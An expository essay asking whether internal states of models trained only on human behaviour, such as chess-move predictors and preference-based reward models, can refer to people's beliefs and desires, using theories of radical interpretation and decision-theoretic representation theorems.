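# Whether representations learned from behaviour can refer to human mental states

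## What is being asked, and of which models?

Many machine learning systems learn from records of what people do. A chess program, for instance, learns from millions of online games to predict a human player's next move. Other systems learn to score answers from pairs in which a person marked the better one. These records do not include what the players believed or what the raters wanted. But people act as they do because of what they believe and want, so a model that predicts their behaviour well may develop internal states that correspond to those beliefs and wants. The question is whether such states refer to the beliefs and wants themselves or only to the resulting behaviour. It arises for any behaviour-only model, meaning one trained only on records of human actions, choices or ratings.

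In the philosophy of mind, a propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a way things might be. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives belief and desire as the standard cases. Somebody can believe that it is hot outside, or want it to be. Belief has a numerical counterpart in credence, the probability a person gives to something, and desire has one in utility. Chalmers points out, though, that there is no obvious absolute scale for how much anyone wants a thing, so utility may come down to preference, which is wanting one thing more than another. A preference is a state of mind, whereas a choice is an act, and a person can choose something other than what they prefer.

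Lambert warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that engineers use "value" for a numerical estimate of future reward, while people who discuss the ethics of AI use it for a moral principle. Here, a value is something a person considers important across many choices, such as honesty or health.

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, and so can be right or wrong about it. AI researchers often use the word for any pattern of activity in a network, but that definition would make the question trivial. Reference is the relation between a representation and the particular thing or property it stands for.

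### Two steps

Getting from a record of behaviour to the claim that a model's state refers to somebody's belief requires two inferences. The first is from the person's behaviour to her mental states, which raises the question of whether what she does settles what she believes and wants. The second is from the model's internal state to what that state is about. The two are easy to conflate because a model that predicts well seems to succeed on both counts.

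Whether behaviour determines a person's mental states is a separate question from whether a model's states refer to them. Even if only one set of beliefs and desires fitted a person's lifetime of choices, a model might predict her from her habits, and its states would then be about habits. Conversely, even if several sets fitted, a state in the model might refer to the desire she really has, if reference depends on a causal link and not on having enough data to single that desire out. People referred to water long before anyone could distinguish H2O from a lookalike with different chemistry. Chalmers cites a version of this case, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, as a reason to think that the content of an AI system's states depends partly on its surroundings.

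Whether the model itself believes or wants anything is a separate question. Chalmers grants that a thermostat may have no attitudes in the ordinary sense, yet it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees. Similarly, a model could represent a person's belief without having any beliefs.

### What the training asks for

A behavioural cloning policy is a model trained to output the action a person took in the same situation. (A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.) Training adjusts the policy until the recorded actions are as probable as it can make them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write this as choosing the policy π that minimises

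Σ log(1 / π(a | x)),

where the sum runs over every recorded action a and the situation x in which the person took it. An action to which the policy gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One to which it gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the policy pays heavily for being surprised.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method as assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally. That matters if the goal is a competent robot, but the formula doesn't use the assumption and has no term for what the person was trying to achieve. Foster and colleagues drop the assumption and let the demonstrator follow any policy. They prove that if this policy is among a finite set Π of candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between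 the learned behaviour and the demonstrator's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. With enough data, the learned policy therefore does what the person does, but the theorem doesn't address the person's reasons for doing it.

A current example is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Chessformer* and trained on blitz games that people played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. It predicts a player's move from the position and the two players' ratings. On a test set of 884,049 positions, its first guess matched the human's move 57.1% of the time.

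A reward model learns from comparisons instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They then fitted a network that gives a reward to each moment of a clip, treating the total as a hidden factor behind the contractors' judgments. The link between score and judgment is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two options have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers option 1 is

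P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons, which again amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The comparisons don't fully determine the scores. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert notes in the same textbook's chapter on reward models. The comparisons don't fix the size of the unit either. For example, somebody with a strong preference who answers carelessly produces the same comparisons as somebody with a mild preference who answers carefully. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) calls the scale of such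 a model arbitrary, and its method resets the scores to a fixed spread at intervals. To settle this ambiguity, the formula assumes a fixed degree of carelessness. Christiano and colleagues added a further assumption, a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious. A reward model therefore always includes assumptions about how people err, and its designers supply at least some of them.

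### Looking inside

Neither objective refers to a mental state, so if a model represents one, the evidence has to come largely from its internals. The two main tools for finding it are probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a given property off a model's internal activity, and interventions, which change that activity to see how the output changes. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) used both on a network that had learned to predict the next character in written records of 16 million human chess games. At each layer the network's activity is a list of 512 numbers. For each square of the board, Karvonen trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of those numbers) to tell which piece, if any, stood there. The best set of probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares correctly in games outside the network's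 training data, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network. He then picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece from the activity, without changing the written game. This edit raised the share of the network's next moves that were legal on a board lacking the piece from 40.5% to 92%, though it also blurred the network's record of some neighbouring pawns.

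Chalmers distinguishes probes from interventions in terms of information and use. A probe shows that activity carries information about something, which is easy to establish because activity correlates with many things, while an intervention shows that the model uses the information in the way one would expect. Probing for mental states is especially difficult because training a probe requires knowing the right answers beforehand. Anyone can look at a chessboard and see where the pawns are, but nobody can observe a player's beliefs in this way. A researcher who labels the data from the player's behaviour has already inferred the player's mental states from that behaviour.

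### Pure and mixed cases

Karvonen's network is a pure case of learning from behaviour, because it started from random weights and was trained only on game records. Any information it holds about the players, including the estimate of their skill that he also found, must have come from their games. The reward models of Christiano and colleagues are also pure cases, since they were trained on clips and comparisons and no prose. Maia-3 is nearly one. It receives the players' ratings as an input and learns to predict the winner as well as the moves, but it is given no description of anybody's thinking. It copies good and bad moves alike, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), which examines its internals, places it in a line of models that mimic human play with all its tendencies and biases.

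Most reward models in use now are mixed cases, because they learn from text as well as from raters' comparisons. Their builders take a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score. That text is full of people saying what they and others believe, want and regret. If a state inside such a model matches what the raters value, it may have come from the comparisons or from the text.

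*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data but built on different language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The shared preference data cannot explain that difference. The result shows that a mixed model, pretrained on text and then trained on behaviour, is poor evidence of what behaviour alone can teach, though it does not show that either model's scores refer to anybody's values.

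Cloning policies can be mixed as well. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a human-like chess policy that takes instructions in ordinary English. Foster and colleagues observe that a language model is also, formally, a cloning policy for writers, because it minimises the same sum with words as the actions. The records differ in content, since sentences, unlike chess moves, often describe minds.

### Ana's cupboards

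A small example lets one see what a pure case has to work with. Every morning Ana opens one of two cupboards. She expects to find tea in the left one with probability p, and coffee in the right one with probability q. Tea is worth u_tea to her, coffee is worth u_coffee, and an empty cupboard is worth nothing. The log-odds of her going left (the natural logarithm of the chance of left divided by the chance of right) are

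b(p·u_tea − q·u_coffee),

where b measures how reliably she picks the option that is better by her own lights. A large b means that she nearly always does, b = 0 means that she might as well toss a coin, and a negative b means that she tends to pick the worse one. Over a long run of mornings she goes left 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. At least three readings of her fit.

| Reading | p | q | u_tea | u_coffee | b | Log-odds of left |
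|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: she likes tea better | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 |
| B: she likes both equally, but is surer of finding the tea | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1 |
| C: she likes coffee better and systematically chooses against her own preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | −1 | −1 × (1 − 2) = 1 |

The tally of lefts and rights gives no reason to reject Reading C, though it looks perverse and most people would reject it at once. Other readings besides these three are also possible, since there are five unknowns and one equation. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible interpretations equally well.

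A cloning policy trained on Ana's choices learns to choose left with 73% probability. A reward model that treats each morning as a comparison of the two cupboards learns to score left 1 higher than right. Both then have the lowest average loss possible on this data, about 0.58 a morning, and each of the three readings yields the same loss.

Suppose a researcher finds a state inside the trained model that predicts Ana's choice. A probe reads it reliably, and setting it to zero drops the model's forecast to 50%. Finding out which reading of Ana is true would not by itself determine what this state refers to. It may refer to her belief that there is tea on the left, in which case it is wrong whenever she lacks that belief, whichever way she goes. If it refers to her desire for tea over coffee, it is wrong if B or C is true of her. If it refers only to her tendency to go left, it is right as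 long as she keeps going left about 73% of the time. Or it may refer to nothing and be just an intermediate number in computing the output, in which case it can't be right or wrong. The probe and the intervention would give the same results in all four cases.

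## How do theories of radical interpretation get from behaviour to beliefs and desires?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what somebody believes, wants and means, using only facts that can be stated without mentioning any of these. Philosophers devised it as a thought experiment about what determines a person's beliefs, desires and meanings, not as a method for fieldwork. In the case of Ana's cupboards, anyone who rejects Reading C, the perverse coffee-lover, relies on something besides the tally of her mornings. The main theories differ over what that is, and over how much the interpreter may know at the start.

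### Quine's linguist

W. V. O. Quine's 1960 version concerns translation. A linguist meets someone whose language is completely unknown to her. In the account given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. Once she has worked out which sounds mean yes and no, she can point at other animals and ask "Gavagai?". The speaker assents when she points at a rabbit and dissents when she points at an owl. Her only evidence is these assents and dissents and the circumstances that prompt them.

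A speaker's behaviour doesn't settle even what "gavagai" refers to. One linguist could translate it as "rabbit" and another as "undetached rabbit part", and both would match every answer the speaker gives, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit. It doesn't help to point at the ear, then at the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the expression the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine thought that whole theories had the same problem. Two linguists who agree about how the world works could attribute different theories of it to the speaker, provided that both theories imply the same observations.

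Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is ordinary underdetermination. Physicists' data also fit more than one theory, and nobody infers that there is no fact about electrons. Quine replied that even after someone settles on a physical theory, and with it all the physical facts, more than one translation fits those facts. Since he held that the physical facts fix every other fact, he concluded that no translation is uniquely correct. This makes indeterminacy a stronger claim than underdetermination, because it means that there is no right answer for the evidence to identify. Quine's argument depends heavily on which physical facts count. He admitted only dispositions to verbal behaviour, and someone who also admits what goes on inside the speaker's head has more facts to use in choosing between translations. Other critics objected that the conclusion would also apply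 to a speaker's own language, leaving people unable to know what they themselves mean by "rabbit".

### Charity, from Wilson to Grandy

In practice the linguist writes down "rabbit", because she assumes that the speaker sees the world much as she does. Neil Wilson had named such an assumption the principle of charity in 1959. He asked how to tell whom a man means by "Caesar" when the man says several things that are true of Julius Caesar and also that Caesar married Boadicea. Wilson proposed picking whoever makes the most of the man's statements true. Quine used charity as a practical maxim. If a translation has people saying too many silly things, the translation is probably wrong. He didn't think that charity revealed which translation was correct.

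Donald Davidson relied much more heavily on charity. His interpreter has to build a theory that gives the condition under which each sentence of the language is true. She starts by finding out which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, so Davidson doesn't begin from bare movements and noises. But Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it states.

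Suppose a speaker holds "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining near her. The interpreter knows neither what the words mean nor what the speaker believes, but could work out either from the other. Following the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what is plain to anyone there, that it is raining, and infers that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. The interpreter checks this on other occasions, then looks at other sentences containing "regnet" and gradually assigns references to single words so that they fit the whole pattern of sentences the speaker holds true.

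Some choices between interpretations remain open even at the end of the process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of a person who calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that she means green by "blue" and has a true belief, or that she means blue and has a false one. Davidson held that either interpretation is acceptable if the interpreter keeps to it consistently, and that nothing in the world favours one over the other.

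Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, observes that the method also forces every successful interpreter to conclude that the speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like the interpreter's own. Davidson used this against scepticism. It is also a reason for care in using the method to discover what people think, because the method guarantees this agreement in advance, so the agreement is not a finding about them.

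In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a correction, which he called the principle of humanity. Suppose a guest who has just arrived at a party says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who maximises truth will take the guest to be right about the man in the garden. Grandy thought the guest was obviously wrong about the man in front of him. He argued that the interpreter should ascribe whatever beliefs and desires make the speaker's relation to the world most like our own, including mistaken beliefs. Davidson's mature view was similar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted the interpreter to make the speaker as intelligible as possible, which sometimes means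 attributing a false belief to her.

### Dennett's test of prediction

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which he developed from 1971 onwards, uses the same kind of assumption to predict behaviour. The interpreter treats the subject as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its position and history, and what it ought to want, given its needs. The interpreter then predicts that the subject will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. For example, a chess player whose queen is plainly under attack presumably knows this and wants to keep the queen, so the interpreter expects the player to move or defend it. If the player does neither, the interpreter revises the attribution, perhaps concluding that the player didn't notice the attack or is setting a trap.

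For Dennett, attributions of beliefs and desires stand as long as their predictions succeed. He didn't think any deeper fact settled which of two sets of attributions was right if they predicted equally well. His test therefore presupposes that somebody has already made attributions. Maia-3 also predicts chess players' moves, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it does so using anything like a player's knowledge of a threat.

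### Lewis's Karl

David Lewis allowed his interpreter far more evidence. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) pieces together his theory from a dozen or so articles and his letters. The interpreter's subject is Karl, an ordinary human being. She may use every physical fact about him, including his bodily make-up, surroundings, ancestry, and what he would have done if his life had gone differently. She may not use any fact already described in terms of belief, desire or meaning.

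Lewis began from folk psychology, the largely unspoken understanding of minds by which people explain and predict one another. It connects beliefs and desires with perception at one end and action at the other. For Lewis, a belief or desire is whatever inner state typically plays the role that folk psychology describes. Its content (that there is tea in the left cupboard, say) is a label that interpreters attach to keep track of this role, much as they use the number 100 to keep track of a kettle's temperature even though nothing in the kettle stands for that number.

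The principles of fit match the labels to typical causes and effects. A state that typically results from round things in front of the eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, though it must also lead to the beliefs that such an experience normally produces. For beliefs and desires together Lewis offered a simplified mathematical version. Let P give a probability to every possible world, meaning every complete way that things might be, and let U give each world a number for how good the subject would find it. When evidence e arrives, P gives way to P(· | e), which drops the worlds that e excludes and scales up the others until they again add up to 1. The value of an act b is then the average of U over the worlds in which the subject does b, weighted by the updated probabilities:

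V(b | e) = Σ P(w | b, e) · U(w),

where the sum runs over all the worlds w. In Elliott's reconstruction, the principle of fit has this form:

A state S includes beliefs P and desires U only if two conditions hold for any evidence e that would move people from S into a state S′. S′ must include the updated beliefs P(· | e) and the same desires U, and people in S′ must do whatever has the highest value V(b | e).

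"Any evidence" includes evidence that the person never receives. In Elliott's example, Karl may be afraid of clowns because he is in a state that would make him run from red noses and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town. What Karl would have done yesterday if he had seen something else also bears on what he believes today, because his actual beliefs and the beliefs he would have had must both come from the same starting P and U.

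For Ana, let e be the sight of both cupboards open and full, so that p and q both become 1. If she prefers tea (Reading A), the log-odds of her going left rise to 4 − 2 = 2, a probability of 88%. If she likes both drinks equally (Reading B), they fall to 2 − 2 = 0, or 50%. Her choices on such mornings therefore distinguish A from B. They can't distinguish A from Reading C, which gives −1 × (2 − 4) = 2, or 88% again. But C breaks the principle of fit, because on that reading Ana regularly takes the option she values less.

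Taken strictly, the principle also excludes Reading A, because somebody who always maximised and valued the left cupboard more would go left every morning, not on 73% of them. Lewis knew that the mathematics idealises, and he thought that folk psychology expects people to be only rational enough to make sense. Elliott stresses this because many commentators think Lewis was looking for the interpretation that makes Karl as rational as possible, whereas Lewis warned against over-rationalising him.

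Many assignments of probabilities and utilities fit a subject's behaviour equally well, even if she maximises expected utility perfectly. Suppose two worlds agree about everything Ana ever sees and does, but in one the tea stays in the closed cupboard overnight, while in the other it vanishes whenever the door shuts and comes back when the door opens. Any sensible P gives the vanishing world a tiny probability. Exchanging the two worlds' probabilities, along with their utilities, leaves V(b | e) unchanged for any act b and evidence e. This is because e holds in both worlds or in neither, and Ana does b in both or in neither, so the sum for V(b | e) includes both worlds or neither. Swapping every such pair of worlds gives an assignment on which Ana behaves identically in every possible circumstance but is almost certain that tea vanishes behind closed doors. Lewis used swaps of this kind in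 1983 to show how badly fit underdetermines content.

Elliott discusses an even odder case, a person who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she then does. Each of her acts is the best of her options because it is the only one. This description is consistent with any record of anyone's choices.

Lewis added the principles of humanity, which serve mainly to choose among assignments that fit equally well. He took the word "humanity" from Grandy, but his principles are more specific. They restrict what people can believe and want. One restriction covers basic desires. In Lewis's words, which Elliott quotes, "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". Wanting mud to treat a wasp sting is intelligible because that desire isn't basic. Another restriction covers what a person finds plausible before seeing the evidence. It rules out the vanishing tea and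 the woman with only one option, because no reasonable person with a normal history of experience would arrive at such beliefs.

The remaining restriction is on gerrymandered contents. For example, nobody has a basic desire for a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. The restriction relies on the idea that some properties are natural, such as being green, because they mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily. Interpreters should prefer the natural ones. Commentators have written a great deal about naturalness, but Elliott regards it as one consideration among several and a distraction from the rest of the theory.

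Lewis said little about these principles beyond giving examples, and he regarded them as presumptions that could fail in a particular case. That is thin support for something so important. The tied assignments agree about everything Ana would do in response to any evidence, so no amount of further observation of her behaviour could replace the principles of humanity as a way to decide between them.

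### How much of this evidence a model has

Quine and Davidson both restrict the interpreter to what people do in circumstances she can observe. Lewis does not. He identifies beliefs and desires with inner physical states according to the roles those states typically play in human beings. In one of his examples, Karl believes he is a fool and wants to be famous, although the best interpretation of Karl on his own would include neither attitude. He has them because he is in two states that, in most people, play the roles of that belief and that desire. Interpreting Karl therefore requires knowing which inner states he is in and what roles those states play in other people. On this theory, two people could behave alike throughout their lives and still differ in what they believe.

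A behaviour-only model has, at best, the kind of evidence Davidson's interpreter has. Its training data contain acts and some of the circumstances, but nothing about anybody's brain. In most respects it has less to go on than the interpreter, who hears whole sentences, can question the speaker, sees the surroundings, and knows from the start which sentences the speaker holds true. A record of chess moves or of raters' choices offers almost none of this. It also doesn't include what people would have done on seeing something else. A cloning policy gives probabilities for situations that never occurred, but it extrapolates these from the record, so an interpreter who wants to know how Karl would react to a clown can't treat them as observations of Karl.

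*Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* distinguishes Davidson's aim of giving a theory of meaning for a language from his aim of showing how meaning rests on behaviour described in neutral terms. It argues that the radical interpreter cannot reach his goal even with the data Davidson allows him.

A network that learns to predict Karl might still develop a structure that mirrors his inner states. But if a differently organised network would predict him equally well, we can't tell from the record which of the two has the right structure.

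### Does interpretation create the belief or discover it?

Interpretationism is the view that having a belief or desire consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. The alternative is that the belief exists independently of interpretation, and the interpreter either discovers it or fails to. Elliott reads Davidson as an interpretationist. On this reading, a speaker's having certain beliefs consists in the principles of interpretation assigning them to her when applied to her behaviour. These principles leave some choices between interpretations open, but Davidson didn't conclude that beliefs are unreal. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

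The comparison with units of measurement works for some of his cases. In one, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, and every sentence keeps its truth value. The comparison works less well for the vanishing tea, because being sure that the tea is still there and being sure that it is gone don't look like the same quantity measured in different units.

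Davidson's account of action raises another difficulty for the idea that behaviour is enough. He explained an act by the belief and desire that together caused it, as when somebody flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that a person may have several reasons for an act but act on only one, which is the one that caused the act. Suppose Ana wants tea and also finds the left-hand door easier to open, so she has two reasons to go left. Her behaviour on other mornings might show which reason moves her in general, but which one moved her today depends on causes inside her, and the act looks the same either way.

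This dispute affects what a model could get wrong. If a person's beliefs consist only in her dispositions to behave, properly interpreted, then a model that captured all those dispositions would leave out nothing that determines what she believes, though particular states inside the model might still track a single habit of hers. If beliefs are inner states distinct from those dispositions, a model could capture all the dispositions and still contain nothing that corresponds to the beliefs.

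Philosophers disagree about which side Lewis was on. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, lists him with Quine, Davidson and Dennett among those who start from agents and their behaviour. Elliott replies that Lewis rejected that picture, and quotes his statement that "I too am a robust realist about beliefs and desires". Lewis's late articles and letters support Elliott. Chalmers's description fits Lewis's best-known paper on the subject, from 1974, which Elliott admits is easy to read that way. Lewis later judged that paper too behaviouristic, and explained that he had conceded too much because it grew out of a conversation with Davidson.

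Robert Williams gives the fullest recent defence of interpretationism in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021). He starts with perception, which he says gets its content from function. The metal strip in a thermostat represents the room's temperature because its function is to bend in response to that temperature, and states of the human senses represent things in roughly the same way. Function can't fully explain the content of beliefs, because a woman may believe on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow and be wrong without any malfunction in her. So for the states between perception and action, Williams holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the person most rational, given her evidence and her dispositions to act. "Rational" here includes drawing sensible conclusions from experience and having intelligible values, as well as choosing suitable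 means to ends. This is a stronger demand than Lewis made, if Elliott is right about Lewis.

Williams doesn't think that behaviour is enough either. The standard counterexample is Ned Block's imaginary creature Blockhead, which matches a human being's responses by looking each one up in an enormous table. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) considers a version that also shares a person's conscious experiences, and calls it "as dumb as a toaster". He originally dealt with such cases by requiring each belief to correspond to a separate inner state. He withdrew this requirement under pressure from critics, since a creature that thought in maps, or with a connectionist network, might have beliefs without a separate inner state for each one. In his revised view, the creature's inner organisation determines which kinds of interpretation are available for it, and rationality selects among those.

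The new version may not rule out that the lookup table has the same beliefs and desires as the person. Williams shows that the two need different interpretations of their detailed inner states. But he also holds that every detailed interpretation yields a plain list of what the creature believes and wants, and his reply gives no explicit reason why the two lists couldn't be the same. To rule this out, he would need to add that a lookup table supports no detailed interpretation at all. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which inner workings are good enough for belief, and it doesn't follow from the rule about rationality.

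Chalmers instead questions Williams's generous notion of rationality. Williams needs this notion to solve what he calls the bubble puzzle, a larger version of the vanishing tea case. A person can perceive and act only within a limited distance, so an interpreter can rearrange her beliefs about everything beyond that distance without changing anything within it. Chalmers thinks perception alone can solve the puzzle. If a person can see that two things are a metre apart, and her concept of a metre gets its content from what she sees, she can combine such distances to think about something 200 metres away, outside the bubble. Williams replies that a deviant distance relation, which matches the ordinary one everywhere that she and her ancestors ever went, may fit the function of her perceptual states just as well.

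Chalmers also doubts that good values and sound induction are part of the idea of an agent. People can easily imagine someone entirely amoral, and can interpret such a person when they meet one. Imagining someone who never learns from experience is only a little harder. It is much harder to imagine someone who accepts "if A then B" and accepts A, but regularly refuses to conclude B. If Chalmers is right, the ban on bedrock cravings for mud is a usually reliable generalisation about human beings, rather than part of what it means to want something. An interpreter who applies it to Ana therefore assumes that she resembles other people.

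## Can choices show what a person believes as opposed to what they want?

Decision theory seems to offer a way to interpret Ana without assuming that she resembles other people. A representation theorem starts from a set of axioms, for example that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It establishes that if a person's preferences obey all the axioms, there is a probability function P and a utility function u such that she always prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. An interpreter who knew her preferences could work out P and u, and take P as her beliefs and u as her desires.

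A representation theorem proves only that a probability function P and a utility function u, read as a person's beliefs and desires, describe her preferences. Meacham and Weisberg objected in 2011 that she might fit this description without having those beliefs and desires, or any at all. An interpretationist can reply that having beliefs and desires consists in having preferences that fit such a description. In *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021), Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept this for the sake of argument, but argue that no existing theorem yields a single P for an ordinary person.

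### How belief and desire trade off

Davidson and Lewis both cited a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. Jeffrey's theory is about preferences between propositions, which are easiest to think of as items of news. Karla prefers X to Y if she would rather learn that X is true. The utility of a piece of news is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For two outcomes that can't both happen,

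u(X or Y) = [P(X)·u(X) + P(Y)·u(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

A proposition that is certain is no news, so it has utility 0.

Suppose that P and u fit all of Karla's preferences. Choose a number c and define

P′(X) = P(X)·(1 + c·u(X)) and u′(X) = u(X) / (1 + c·u(X)).

Multiplying the two gives P′(X)·u′(X) = P(X)·u(X), so the changes in probability and utility offset each other. Since u′ is higher whenever u is higher, the new utilities rank propositions in the same order as the old ones. The new description therefore fits Karla's preferences exactly as well as the old one. The only restriction is that 1 + c·u(X) must be positive for every possible X, because a probability can't be negative.

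Suppose Karla is waiting to hear whether she will be promoted, kept on or dismissed. On a pessimistic reading, she gives these outcomes probabilities P = (0.40, 0.44, 0.16) and utilities u = (1, 0, −2.5). Setting c = 0.2 gives a fearful reading, on which she thinks dismissal is half as likely as before but minds it twice as much.

| News | P, pessimistic | u, pessimistic | P′, fearful | u′, fearful |
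|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted | 0.40 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Promoted or kept on | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Kept on | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Promoted or dismissed | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Kept on or dismissed | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0.52 | −0.77 |
| Dismissed | 0.16 | −2.5 | 0.08 | −5 |

The news is ranked in the same order in both columns of utilities, so Karla would make the same choices on either reading. But pessimistic Karla thinks she will most likely be kept on, whereas fearful Karla thinks promotion is the most likely outcome. If promotion and dismissal are the best and worst things that could happen to her, c can lie anywhere between −1 and 0.4, and her preferences are compatible with any probability of dismissal between 0 and 56%.

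Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to two temperature scales fails here, because changing c reverses which of two outcomes Karla thinks is more likely, while switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer.

The result also creates a problem for the first step in Davidson's method of interpretation. In his later work, the interpreter observes which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. From these preferences she identifies the speaker's expression for "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". She then uses Bolker's theorem to find out which sentences the speaker holds true. But Karla gives "I won't be dismissed" a probability of 0.84 on the pessimistic reading and 0.92 on the fearful one. If holding a sentence true requires a probability of at least 0.9, Karla holds this one true only on the fearful reading. The interpreter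 is supposed to apply the principle of charity to the sentences Karla holds true, so she would have to apply it without knowing which sentences those are.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate the problem when they claim that the same thing happens with any two logically independent propositions, unless Karla regards them as almost certainly false or almost neutral. Their example compares her hope that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career with her hope that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. If Karla doesn't mind where it snows, the two propositions are equally desirable, so 1 + c·u is the same for both. Their probabilities then rise or fall in the same proportion, and the one she thinks likelier stays the same. A change of c can reverse the order of two propositions only if the difference in how much she values them is large enough to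 outweigh the difference in their probabilities.

They do mention an exception. If Karla's utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, any c other than 0 would make some probability negative, so there would be only one P. They reply that people probably don't have unlimited desires, and that it would be strange if having beliefs required them.

Because of this trade-off, a model trained only on behaviour can predict Karla perfectly without separate states for her beliefs and desires. It could store the product of probability and utility for each outcome (−0.4 for dismissal), along with any one of the matching sets of probabilities. Reward models have a similar ambiguity. A rater may prefer one answer because they think it more likely to be true or because they care more about its being true, and a single score doesn't separate the two.

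### Three ways to fix the probabilities

Decision theorists have several ways to get a single probability function P. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of them works for an interpreter, which leaves interpretationists with a trilemma. A theorem either leaves Karla's beliefs underdetermined, as Bolker's does, or sets conditions that no real person's preferences could meet, or relies on information that the interpreter can't get.

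If someone is offered the same prize for betting correctly on snow in London or on snow in Copenhagen, she will bet on the city where she thinks snow is likelier. Because the prize is the same, its value can't explain her choice. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 builds on this idea. Savage represents every act as a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. If a person's preferences between acts satisfy his demanding axioms, he can derive from them a single probability function, along with utilities that are fixed except for their unit and zero point.

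To do this, he needs Karla to have preferences about every such function. These include constant acts, which produce the same consequence whatever happens, and that consequence has to be worth the same to her in every state. Many of these acts are impossible. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, some act must have the same consequence in that state as in one where humanity lasts another 200,000 years. Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough, but even two raise the same problem.

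This problem matters more for some uses of the theorem than for others. An economist who wants to know whether Karla expects snow can offer her ten pounds on either city and ignore the meteorite. An interpretationist who uses the theorem to say what belief is would have to hold that people have beliefs only if they have preferences about acts they know to be impossible. Bets also have to be explained to the person who takes them. Davidson rejected Frank Ramsey's earlier method, which uses gambles, because Davidson's interpreter doesn't yet speak that person's language. The records that behaviour-only models learn from also rarely contain matched bets of this kind.

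James Joyce kept Jeffrey's theory and added a second relation, being more confident in one proposition than in another. If Karla's confidence is coherent and fits her preferences, only one of the probability functions that Bolker's theorem allows will match it. But Joyce treats confidence as basic and says explicitly that it doesn't reduce to preference. So we can use his theorem to find Karla's probabilities only if we already know which outcomes she thinks are more likely.

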